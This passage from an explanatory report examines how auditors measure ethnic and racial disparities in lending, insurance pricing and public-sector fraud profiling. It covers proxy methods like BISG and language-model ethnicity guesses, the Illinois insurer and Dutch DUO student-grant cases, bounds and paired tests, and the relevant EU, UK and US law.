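| 60% of members and 40% of non-members in Northside; 90% and 80% in Southside | 3.4 | 29.0 | 15.9 |

An auditor who assigns each person to their most likely group labels everyone in Northside a member and everyone in Southside a non-member, and so compares the two areas instead of the two groups. This halves the measured gap for the first lender, because each labelled group contains both members and non-members. It nearly doubles the measured gap for the second lender, because that lender treats the areas differently and many people live in the area where their group is the minority. The cutoff also matters, since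 an auditor who required 70% certainty before labelling anyone a member would find no members to compare.

Fractional counting gives the correct result for the second lender but is badly wrong for the first. Everyone in Northside has the same probability of membership, so the calculation gives members and non-members there the same approval rate, 62%, when the real rates are 50% and 80%. The method can detect differences in approval rates between areas but not within them.

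Chen and colleagues proved the general result in 2019. With calibrated probabilities and enough data, the estimated rate for a group differs from the real one by

−E[Cov(member, approved | surname, area)] / P(member)

The covariance is negative when, among people with the same surname and area, the lender approves members less often than others. For the first lender it averages −0.0495, and 35% of applicants are members, so the estimate is 14.1 points too high, at 64.1% instead of 50%. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, but their example requires it. They cite the finding that the method will under-report the gap if Black people are less likely than white people to receive a loan.

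They describe the condition for bias as race-based discrimination in the lender's decisions, but the formula covers more than that. A model that used only surname and area would have a covariance of zero, because it would treat everyone with the same surname and area alike. Lenders also look at income and debts. If members of the group are poorer than neighbours with the same surname, an attribute-blind model that considers only ability to repay will approve them less often, and the audit will understate the gap. Fractional counting therefore works best for discrimination by postcode and is much less reliable for disparities that come from a lender's other data.

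With the third lender, the error goes the other way, and both methods greatly exaggerate the gap. This lender approves fewer people in the area where most members live but favours members within each area, as an affirmative action scheme might.

Studies of real data have found that estimating race can make racial gaps look larger or smaller than they are. According to Xin and colleagues, two studies of mortgages found that regressions using BISG tended to exaggerate the gaps. Later studies of loans found smaller gaps with estimated race than with their benchmarks, at least for some ways of using the estimates. An auditor who knows only that BISG is inaccurate therefore can't tell whether to adjust a result up or down.

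Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues proposed adding the outcome to the calculation. If a lender refuses members of a racial group more often, a refusal is evidence that the applicant belongs to that group, and BISG doesn't use that evidence. One of their methods combines census counts with a smaller dataset that records race to estimate the racial make-up of each area separately for each outcome. This produced better estimates of disparity on home loan and voter data, but it requires some records of race from the setting being audited, which many auditors lack.

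### Errors that follow the neighbourhood

Regulators and companies usually put estimated race into a regression, instead of only comparing raw averages, so that they can adjust for legitimate factors. Xin and colleagues tested this approach on 1.85 million voters with driving licences in the 100 North Carolina ZIP codes with the most voters. The state records voters' self-reported race, so the researchers could run each regression twice, once with the recorded race and once with the most likely race according to BIFSG. Each voter's price was the average car insurance quote for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code.

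BIFSG labelled 81% of voters correctly, whereas labelling everyone white would have been correct for 67%. It labelled 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% as white. Of the people it labelled Black, 74% were Black and most of the others were white.

The next table shows how much more Black drivers paid per month than white drivers.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Self-reported race | Estimated race |
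|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Age and sex | $2.55 | $3.26 |
| Age, sex, and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment | $1.74 | $2.27 |

Mislabelling mixes the groups together, which on its own would shrink the measured gap. Xin and colleagues isolated this effect by replacing each person's price with the average for their true racial group. The people labelled Black then paid $2.08 more than the true white average, a figure lowered by the white people among them. The people labelled white paid $0.37 more, mostly because of the Black people among them. The difference is $1.71, about a third less than the real gap of $2.66.

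The estimate was $3.42, twice that figure, so something else was increasing it. BIFSG uses the ZIP code, and its errors vary with the ZIP code's racial make-up. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had above the statewide proportion, the number of people labelled Black rose by about 22 relative to the true number. (The paper defines this error with the opposite sign, but the averages it reports fit only this reading.) A white person labelled Black is therefore likely to live in a mostly Black area, where quotes are higher for everyone, and a Black person labelled white is likely to live in a mostly white area, where quotes are lower. As a result, estimated race predicted the price better than real race did.

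In all three of Xin and colleagues' comparisons, the gap for Black drivers came out 28% to 31% too large. For Asian and Hispanic drivers, the adjusted gaps were within about 5% of the correct ones. Xin and colleagues nevertheless put more emphasis on the shrinkage, and warn that audits could miss real disparities. Their proof that mixing must shrink the differences assumes that errors in each direction roughly balance. They describe misclassification between Black and white voters as comparatively balanced, but BIFSG labelled 140,072 Black voters white and only 82,036 white voters Black.

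The distortion is probably larger in these data than it would be in a real audit. The price depended only on ZIP code, age and sex, so errors that varied with location tended to vary with price. Actual premiums also reflect driving records, vehicles and credit scores, which would weaken that link or add others.

### An audit of 34 Illinois car insurers

Some audits have no names and rely on area alone. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker reanalysed quotes that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2017 for 34 insurers across 923 Illinois ZIP codes. Every quote was for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. Huang and Hooker classed the 104 ZIP codes where at least half the residents were not white as minority.

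The average quote was $482 a year in minority ZIP codes, about 35% more than the $356 average elsewhere. The state's figures for insurers' losses per vehicle were only about 12% higher in minority ZIP codes. For each insurer, the researchers regressed the logarithm of the price on minority status, the state's loss figure and whether the ZIP code was in Chicago. At comparable risk, drivers in minority ZIP codes paid more at all 34 companies, with the difference ranging from $34 a year at Garrison to $158 at Metropolitan Property and Casualty.

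An insurer with little data can pass an ordinary significance test simply because its estimated gap is too imprecise to rule out zero. Huang and Hooker reversed the burden of proof with an equivalence test, which an insurer passes only if the whole margin of error lies within a tolerance set beforehand. They required the gap to be under 5% of the average premium, or $18.51, and the ratio between the two prices to stay within the 80% rule used in employment cases. All 34 insurers failed, half of them only because of the dollar limit.

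The margin of error is also hard to calculate. In a textbook regression, each outcome is a prediction plus random noise, and the standard error measures how much the estimate would vary if the noise were different. An insurer's pricing formula has no noise, so submitting the same driver and ZIP code again at the same time returns the same quote. The regression's residuals are instead the gaps between a simple equation and a more complicated pricing formula, and these gaps can be systematically larger in some kinds of area than in others.

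The usual formula for the variance of the estimates is σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X holds the characteristics of every ZIP code and σ² is a single average of the squared misses. The corrected version uses each ZIP code's own miss, rᵢ, together with its characteristics, xᵢ:

(XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ rᵢ² xᵢxᵢᵀ) (XᵀX)⁻¹

The correction can raise or lower the standard error. For the minority coefficient, it raised the standard error from 0.017 to 0.030 at Economy Preferred and lowered it from 0.017 to 0.013 at State Farm. The price gaps were large enough to detect with either formula, so the main result didn't change. The correction also treats the ZIP codes as a random sample from a larger population, but the data already cover so much of one state that it isn't clear what that population would be.

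The correction mattered much more in the test for proxy discrimination. This test, which follows Pope and Sydnor, checks whether the coefficient on a suspected proxy, here the state's loss figure, changes when the auditor adds minority status to the regression. To judge whether a change is larger than chance would produce, the auditor needs the variance of the difference between two estimates, A and B:

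Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The two regressions use the same prices in the same ZIP codes, so their estimates move together. Errors they share largely cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other, just as weighing someone with and without a coat on the same faulty scale gives a good estimate of the coat's weight. Huang and Hooker say that standard practice treats the estimates as independent and drops the covariance term. Including it made the standard errors 92% smaller on average, which implies a correlation of about 0.99 between the estimates.

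At Metropolitan Property and Casualty, the coefficient changed by 12.5%. This was 1.34 standard errors with the uncorrected formula, below the 1.645 needed for significance, and 15.73 with the corrected one. None of the 34 insurers' changes were significant with the uncorrected formula, but all were with the corrected one. The researchers flagged an insurer only if its coefficient also changed by more than 10%, which 16 did.

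The change from none to 34 is less dramatic than it sounds because the uncorrected formula was a poor benchmark. Two regressions on the same data give correlated estimates whether or not the prices contain noise. The 10% threshold was also the researchers' judgment, and it put Geico Indemnity, at 10.2%, over the line and Metropolitan Group, at 9.3%, under it.

The proxy test also adds little to the price comparison. By the omitted-variable formula, the change in the coefficient equals the minority price gap multiplied by the slope describing how minority status varies with risk across ZIP codes. That slope is the same for every insurer because they all share the same ZIP codes and state loss figures. The published results fit this, with a change of about 9% of the gap in log price at each of Metropolitan Property and Casualty, Farmers, Geico Indemnity and Garrison. An insurer with a price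 gap would therefore also show a change in the coefficient. The test can't show which of an insurer's own rating factors produced the gap, because the researchers had only the state's figure to test.

Huang and Hooker call the results an illustration of their methods, not a definitive audit of any company. The data describe ZIP codes, so they show a gap between areas, not between white and minority customers. The loss figures date from 2012 to 2014 and combine all insurers, and the insurance industry had already objected that they are a poor substitute for each company's own losses. The evidence is solid that premiums for this one driver in 2017 were higher in minority areas than the state's loss figures would predict. It is unknown how much of the difference an insurer could justify with better risk data.

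### Language models in place of BISG

Auditors who have people's names could ask a language model to guess each person's ethnicity. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (January 2026), Dasanaike gave models a voter's full name and county and asked for one racial category. The abstract compares an accuracy of up to 84.7% for language models with 68.2% for BISG, but these figures come from different samples. The 84.7% comes from a sample of 300 Florida voters, on which BISG scored 79.8%. The 68.2% comes from a sample of 10,000 Florida voters, on which the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 83.8%.

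That version of BISG used only surnames. Dasanaike's *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (October 2026) adds a fairer comparison that also gives BISG first and middle names. The table shows the percentage of Florida voters each method classified correctly.

| Voters | BISG, surname only | BISG, full name | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.2 | 78.0 | 83.8 |
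| White | 86.8 | 91.5 | 88.4 |
| Black | 48.8 | 67.0 | 81.7 |
| Hispanic | 88.8 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| Asian | 48.5 | 60.4 | 72.8 |

Nearly two-thirds of the language model's apparent lead over BISG came from using first names. The rest is still substantial and comes from Black and Asian voters. The samples contained equal numbers from all four groups, which put BISG at a disadvantage because it identifies white voters much better than Black or Asian ones, and most real voters are white. Both methods also located voters only by county, a much larger area than auditors normally use with BISG.

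For an audit, it matters more whether the errors are related to wealth. BISG mislabels Black voters as white more often in richer areas. Language models roughly halved this effect for Black voters but didn't reduce it for Hispanic voters. Hispanic voters with names that sound white tend to live in richer areas, so a method that relies on names also mislabels Hispanic voters as white more often there. For Asian voters, there was little room for improvement because their names are distinctive enough that BISG hardly depends on location.

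These errors affect estimates of racial gaps. Dasanaike compared each method's estimates with the actual gaps in three outcomes: how often people vote, whether they live in a higher-income area, and whether they are registered Democrats. BISG underestimated the gaps. The language models were the most accurate for voting and neighbourhood income, which vary with location. BIRDiE, a statistical correction to BISG, overestimated those two gaps but was the most accurate for party registration. As Dasanaike applied it, BIRDiE assumes that people of the same race have the same chance of an outcome wherever they live, which would be a poor assumption for insurance prices.

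Most language models return a single category, so an auditor who uses one must again label everyone with their most likely group. Where a model does provide probabilities, they may be wrong. GPT-4o's were overconfident, with an average error of 0.16 compared with 0.10 for BISG. Dasanaike reduced the error to 0.03 by training a small classifier on a language model's labels. Although this classifier was well calibrated on average, the margins of error calculated from it contained the real racial gap in only 5 of 12 comparisons for voting and income, and in none of 6 for party registration.

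The choice of model also matters a lot. Of the 35 models that Dasanaike tested in four states, 30 beat surname-only BISG in every state. But with reasoning at its lowest setting, only Gemini 3.8 Flash consistently beat the version of BISG that uses full names. Newer and more powerful models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.4 mini classified 73% of voters correctly with reasoning turned off. With reasoning set to high, it labelled 91% of them white and classified only 33% correctly.

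An auditor can inspect and reproduce every step of BISG. A commercial model, however, may change without notice, and using it means sending customers' names to another company. Models that run on the auditor's own computers avoid both problems. The best of these, a DeepSeek model, came within a point of full-name BISG in every state when Dasanaike enabled reasoning.

Language models are most attractive where BISG isn't available. Without surname tables, Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified the sect of 66.5% of a sample of Lebanese voters from seven sects. It was right for 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34% of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other Christians. Dasanaike didn't test British names. Many Black Caribbean families in Britain have English surnames, so a model would probably confuse them with white British people, much as BISG confuses Black and white Americans.

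### Testing rules in Colorado and New York

In 2021 Colorado passed a law that forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected characteristics. Two years later its insurance regulator drafted a rule on how life insurers should test for such discrimination. The draft would have required insurers to estimate applicants' race with BIFSG each year and regress approvals and premiums on the estimates, adjusting for age, sex, tobacco use, and the type and size of policy. A statistically significant racial gap of more than five percentage points in approvals, or 5% in price, would have led to further tests to find the variables responsible.

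Errors like those in North Carolina could easily change the result of such a test. An estimate 28% too high would turn a real price gap of 4% into 5.1%, over the limit, while mixing alone would turn a gap of 7% into 4.5%, below it. Small insurers could also pass because they have too few applicants for a gap to be statistically significant. An insurer that approved 70 of 100 white applicants and 60 of 100 Black applicants would pass for this reason, even though the gap is twice the limit. Huang and Hooker's equivalence test would instead return "insufficient information".

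In June 2024 the life insurance industry proposed an alternative that would have allowed BISG and other methods and, more importantly, adjusted for the model's own output. This adjustment removes most of what the test is meant to find. If a model gives people in a minority area worse scores and the insurer prices according to the score, people with equal scores pay equal prices, so the gap disappears once the test adjusts for the score.

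Colorado has adopted neither version. In *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), the law firm Debevoise noted that the 2023 draft had not been updated and objected that BIFSG would introduce a significant error rate. The state has instead extended a separate regulation, on how insurers govern their use of data and models, from life insurers to car and health insurers. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2025), reported that the newly covered insurers had to comply by 1 July 2026.

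The governance regulation requires insurers to describe their statistical testing in an annual report, but the regulator has waived this requirement because it never settled what the testing should be. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) limited the waiver to life insurers' reports for 2024 and 2025 and required later reports to describe the tests. The version of 10 June 2026 instead extends the waiver to car and health insurers and keeps it in force until Colorado adopts a testing rule, according to *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a summary by the compliance firm ResourcePro. The ban on unfair discrimination still applies, but Colorado doesn't yet require insurers to use BIFSG or to report the results of any particular test. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* is therefore wrong to group Colorado with states that already make firms demonstrate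 that their pricing doesn't discriminate.

New York's financial regulator relies on guidance, and in a circular letter of July 2024 it encouraged insurers to assess whether their underwriting and pricing disproportionately harm protected groups. As Xin and colleagues explain, the regulator doesn't expect insurers to collect data on race for this purpose. Insurers can use data they already hold, or infer race using "accepted statistical methodologies". A draft from January 2024 suggested measures such as the ratio between groups' approval rates, but didn't specify whether to adjust for risk first.

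The New York letter lets insurers choose the method. An insurer could label each person with their most likely race or count each person fractionally across races. In the example of the first lender, labelling measures the 30-point gap as 15 points, and fractional counting measures it as 8.

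## Audits that obtain the attribute, bound the disparity or vary the input

The best alternative to guessing each person's ethnicity is to get real data, either from the customers or from an organisation that already holds it. If that isn't possible, an auditor can calculate the largest and smallest gaps between groups that the known totals allow, or change one detail of an application and see whether the decision changes.

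### Asking customers

A company already knows what it decided about each customer, so it only has to ask a random sample of them which group they belong to. The invented lender introduced at the start approved 70% of group A and 50% of group B. With a sample of 400 applicants, half from each group, it could measure that 20-point gap to within about 9 points. If only a tenth of applicants belonged to group B, a random sample of 400 would contain about 40 of them, and the margin of error would grow to 16 points. The lender could reduce this margin by sampling more heavily in areas where many members of group B live, then weighting the answers to correct for the oversampling.

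A larger problem is that people who reply may differ from those who don't. Suppose 40% of approved applicants reply but only 20% of refused ones. The measured approval rates are then 82% and 67%, a gap of 16 points. The lender can correct this because it knows how many people it refused in total. But if refused members of group B reply only 10% of the time, perhaps because they distrust the lender, the measured gap falls to 2 points, or 4 after the same correction. To correct for that, the lender would need to know how many of the people it refused belong to group B, which is what it was trying to find out.

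Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that people applying for jobs in fields dominated by the other sex may withhold their sex for fear of discrimination. Some may be more willing to tell an independent body. The company would send that body its decisions, identified by reference numbers, and get back only a total for each group. A national statistics office that already holds this information can do the same without a survey.

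### The Dutch student-finance case

The Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) pays students who live away from their parents a grant that is about €2,000 a year larger, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. Some students claimed the larger grant while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk profile to help decide whom to check. The profile scored more than 350,000 students, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025).

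The profile was a set of fixed rules, with no machine learning. It gave each student between 0 and 180 points for type of education, age and distance from the parents' address, which DUO measured using the two postcodes. Vocational students, younger students and those registered close to their parents got more points, and a score of 60 or more counted as high risk. DUO's staff then worked down the list for each region and chose whom to investigate. DUO kept no record of anyone's migration background.

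In June 2023 journalists reported that over 95% of the students appealing against DUO's decisions had a migration background. The government commissioned the accountancy firm PwC, which analysed migration statistics by postcode but couldn't establish with certainty from this indirect evidence whether DUO had treated similar students alike. Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with 'non-Dutch' names targeted* (2024) quotes the education ministry as admitting that students were more likely to get a home visit if they had a surname that didn't sound Dutch or lived in a neighbourhood with many migrants. The government apologised in March 2024.

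Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, has data on where residents and their parents were born, so it could provide the figures needed to test for bias by origin. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* reports that the agency, known as DUO, sent the office its records with each student's citizen service number, and the office matched them to its own data. The office returned only totals for groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten, so DUO and its auditors never learned any individual's background.

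Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these totals to follow the 248,650 students who held the grant in February 2014. It counted students as having a non-European background if they or at least one parent were born outside Europe.

| Stage | Share with a non-European background | How much likelier than for students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|---|
| All grant holders | 22.0% | |
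| Rated high risk by the profile | 36.0% | 2.0 times |
| Selected by staff for a check | 63.2% | 6.2 times |

Staff selected 2,810 students, including about 3.2% of those with a non-European background and 0.5% of those of Dutch origin. The profile accounted for only part of the difference. Staff still chose students with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin among students it had rated high risk, and 1.8 times as often among those it had rated low risk. An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed most of the disparity. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and pointed out that work instructions, such as the rule that exempted student houses from home visits, can also cause bias. It didn't investigate which explanation was right.

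The totals also show which of the profile's inputs acted as proxies. In 2014, 63% of students on the lowest-level vocational courses had a non-European background, compared with 13% at universities. The share was over 40% among students who lived within a kilometre of their parents but in a different postcode, and 11% among those more than 50 kilometres away. Age partly offset the effects of course type and distance, because students over 25 more often had a non-European background and the profile gave older students fewer points.

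In 2019 the profile rated students with a non-European background high risk 0.9 times as often as students of Dutch origin. This apparent improvement mostly reflects missing data. DUO often had no address for the parents of refugees and other recent immigrants, so the profile put these students in an "unknown" category. Students born in the Netherlands to non-European parents were still over-represented in the high-risk categories. Staff still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

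The audit couldn't determine whether these students misused the grant more often, because DUO had checked too few students at random to compare the groups. Students with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a home visit that found no misuse. That is less than the 6.2 times for selection, so checks on them probably found misuse more often. This may not show that the profile worked, because DUO itself decided what counted as misuse. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), a few conversations with neighbours could be enough, and DUO lost a quarter of the court cases that students brought.

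In October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that evidence from a discriminatory checking process was invalid. The following month the government announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students. According to Privacy-Web's *DUO discrimineerde met risicoscore fraudeaanpak*, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that DUO had no objective justification for the distinctions it made.

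Holstege and colleagues later used the case to test a method for auditors who have no data on groups. The method sorts people into clusters by their characteristics and looks for any that the system treats unusually. In one cluster the profile rated 50% of students high risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two. Students in that cluster were more often on vocational courses and lived closer to their parents. Using the totals from Statistics Netherlands, they estimated that 41% of the students in that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the others.

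The method found the right students, but this was an easy test. The profile gave points for vocational education and for living near one's parents, so clusters defined by those characteristics were bound to have different ratings. Without the official totals, an auditor would have known that DUO targeted vocational students who lived near their parents, but not that this was an ethnic disparity.

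### The largest and smallest possible gap

An auditor who can't link records can often still combine two sets of totals. A lender knows how many people it approved in each area, and the census gives the area's ethnic make-up. Suppose an area has N applicants, M of them members of a group, and the lender approves A people. Then

max(0, A + M − N) ≤ approved members ≤ min(A, M)

The upper limit holds because approved members can't outnumber either the approvals or the members. The lower limit holds because at most N − M approvals can go to non-members, so any approvals beyond that number must go to members.

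The earlier example for testing the estimation methods had 100 applicants in each area, including 60 members in Northside and 10 in Southside. One lender approved 50% of members and 80% of non-members in both areas, for a total of 62 people in Northside and 77 in Southside. The table shows what an auditor could work out from those totals alone. It also includes another lender, which approves hardly anyone in Northside.

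| | Lender with the 50% and 80% rates | Lender that avoids Northside |
|---|---|---|
| People approved in Northside | 62 | 10 |
| People approved in Southside | 77 | 95 |
| Approved members, out of 70 | 22 to 70 | 5 to 20 |
| Members' approval rate | 31% to 100% | 7% to 29% |
| Non-members' approval rate | 90% down to 53% | 77% down to 65% |
| Members' rate compared with non-members' | 59 points lower to 47 points higher | 70 to 37 points lower |

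For the lender with the 50% and 80% rates, the real gap is 30 points, but the totals are consistent with either severe discrimination against members or strong favouritism towards them. For the lender that avoids Northside, members' approval rate is at least 37 points lower, however the approvals were distributed within each area. An auditor can therefore use bounds to prove a disparity when a lender treats segregated areas very differently, but can learn little from them about unequal treatment within an area.

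Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this approach in *Beyond Internal Data*. In their example, a bank knows its applicants' savings and occupations, and a public dataset gives occupation and ethnicity. Savings, occupation and ethnicity each have two values, so there are eight combinations. The known totals leave two quantities free to vary, like the numbers of approved members in Northside and Southside. The researchers tried up to 10,000 pairs of values for these quantities and calculated the gap for each pair.

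In 25,000 simulated cases with known answers, the range always contained the real answer. But the range for the difference in approval rates was 57 percentage points wide on average, so it will often include both no gap and a very large one. For the ratio of approval rates, where regulators use 0.8 as a warning sign, the average width was 1.83.

Ramineni and colleagues also suggest using the average of all the possible gaps as an estimate. Its errors averaged almost zero across the simulations, which they call reasonably accurate, but they generated the cases at random, so errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The errors had a standard deviation of 15 points, so the estimate in an audit of one company could be wrong by that much or more.

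The results on real data were more encouraging. In a standard American income dataset, every ratio consistent with the totals was below 0.8, so an auditor could have flagged a disparity without knowing anyone's sex. Getting a single figure instead of a range requires an assumption, such as that savings are unrelated to ethnicity among people in the same occupation. Fractional counting failed in the previous section because it relied on this kind of assumption.

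The method also assumes that the public data is correct for the people in the audit. A lender's applicants may not resemble the residents of their area, particularly if people who expect a refusal don't apply. When the two datasets disagree, Ramineni and colleagues keep the public figures, so the result describes the census population more than the lender's applicants. So far they have tested the method on only three yes-or-no variables, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables.

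### Changing only the postcode or the name

A paired test submits the same application twice with one detail changed. It needs no sensitive data about real people, and an outsider can sometimes run one without the company's help. Citizens Advice varied names and postcodes in its insurance quotes, and Wong varied ZIP codes in the triage experiment.

Suppose an auditor runs each of 1,000 loan applications through a lender's model twice, once with a postcode from a mostly white area and once with one from a mostly Asian area. The decision stays the same for 940 applications. The model refuses 45 only with the Asian area's postcode and 15 only with the white area's. The postcode therefore changes the decision for 6% of applications, but the refusal rate is 3 percentage points higher with the Asian area's postcode. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least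 this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests.

Some models, including most language models, can give different answers to the same input, so the auditor should also resubmit unchanged applications to see how often that happens. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, a single decision that changes when only the postcode is altered proves that the model uses the postcode.

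A paired test doesn't measure the disparity among real customers. If a cue has the same effect on everyone and the groups are otherwise alike in what the model considers, then

gap between groups = effect of the cue × (share of members who have it − share of non-members who have it)

For the invented insurer, the two shares were 60% and 10%, so its £15 surcharge produced a gap of only £7.50. A paired test measures the £15 surcharge, but the auditor has to get the two shares from another source. If the group were spread evenly across the country, the same surcharge would produce no gap.

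The opposite mistake is to treat a negative result as proof of fairness. The insurer's model doesn't use names, so changing a customer's name would have no effect, even though members of the group pay more on average. Changing a student's surname would also have had no effect on the score from DUO's profile, which didn't use surnames. An auditor could have changed a student's distance from home and seen the score change, but DUO already knew it would, and only the linked records showed who lived close to their parents.

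Researchers sometimes describe such tests as checks of counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision about someone stay the same if their ethnicity were different. As Wang and colleagues explain, the formal version usually relies on a model of cause and effect. Someone of a different ethnicity might also have grown up in another neighbourhood and had a different income. Swapping a name leaves neighbourhood and income unchanged, so it tests something much narrower.

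The altered applications also need to be plausible. A surgeon's salary combined with a postcode made up entirely of student halls may produce a result that no real customer would get. As in the triage experiment, the test can't separate the effects of income and ethnicity unless the auditor chooses areas that differ in only one of them.

### What the law permits and requires

European data protection law normally forbids organisations from processing special category data such as ethnicity. Age and sex are not in this category, so testing for differences by either is legally simpler. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for companies that supply high-risk AI systems and need sensitive data to detect and correct bias.

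The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and widened it. It now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as suppliers and users of other AI systems. They must meet strict conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- the organisation pseudonymises the data, limits its re-use and controls who sees it;
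- no other party receives or gets access to it;
- the organisation deletes it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is sooner;
- its records explain why it needed the data.

The ban on sharing seems to rule out collecting data on customers' ethnicity and passing the records to an outside auditor. The Dutch method avoids this problem because the sensitive data stays at the statistics office, which returns only totals.

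Article 4a permits testing but doesn't generally require it. For the newly covered organisations, the regulation states that it creates no obligation to look for bias. Suppliers of high-risk systems do have such a duty, but the 2026 amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The listed uses include life and health insurance pricing but not car insurance. A profile like DUO's might fall outside the Act altogether, since the Act isn't meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people.

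British law has a broader exception, which applies whether or not an organisation uses AI. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, an organisation can process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation if it needs the data to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment. It can't use the data to make decisions about a particular person, and must stop using someone's data if they object in writing.

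Public bodies in Britain also have something close to a duty to test. The Equality Act requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether it was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the supplier's refusal to reveal its training data as an excuse. Private companies have no equivalent general duty, though they are liable for indirect discrimination even if they never looked for it. Financial firms must monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others, but the rules don't specifically require them to record ethnicity.

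The United States has moved in the other direction on lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026. It removes the "effects test", which had applied disparate impact to lending. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the Bureau had already stopped using the test and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. An audit that finds only a racial gap in approvals would therefore no longer give this regulator grounds to act.

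The change may not last. The consumer law organisation NCLC argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that it contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, the courts and regulators. Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading of the law. Mortgage lenders remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims in 2015. Leung (2026) lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states whose own laws still recognise such claims.

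Even where the law prohibits unjustified disparities, measuring one doesn't decide the case, because a court still has to judge whether the aim was legitimate and the practice necessary. A study for the Dutch human rights institute concluded that quantitative methods alone can't prove or prevent discrimination (summarised in College voor de Rechten van de Mens, *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes*, 2026).

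### The privacy objection

A company that records its customers' ethnicity can leak it, use it for something else or discriminate with it directly. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies advised that any processing of sensitive data to detect bias should remain strictly necessary and within clear limits. The digital rights group EDRi is more critical, and its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists the processing of special category data among the areas where the amendment weakens or complicates safeguards. Most organisations have no duty to test, which supports EDRi's criticism, because a company can now justify holding sensitive data by citing an audit whose results it needn't publish.

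The main reply is that keeping no record doesn't protect people from discrimination. DUO had no record of migration background, and its checks still fell disproportionately on students from migrant families for over a decade. The European Disability Forum stresses in its *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) that biased AI can harm disabled people. Estimating ethnicity with a method such as BISG doesn't avoid the privacy problem, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive fact can count as sensitive data. A wrong guess about someone's ethnicity can also offend or harm them.

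These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because an audit needs group totals and most of the privacy risk comes from individual records. Statistics Netherlands showed that a company or agency can get the totals without holding the records. Rounding the totals and withholding small groups protects privacy but makes it harder to detect disparities that affect few people. This approach also requires a statistics office with suitable data and permission to match them. Britain has no population register like the Dutch one, so an auditor there would have to use census matching or surveys.

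A Dutch state commission on discrimination has gone further and proposed that public services stop using data-driven profiling. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports the commission's warning that selecting people by postcode, education or income can easily lead to prohibited distinctions. Stopping profiling would have removed DUO's risk profile, but not necessarily the disparity, because staff selected students with a non-European background more often even when the profile had rated them low risk.
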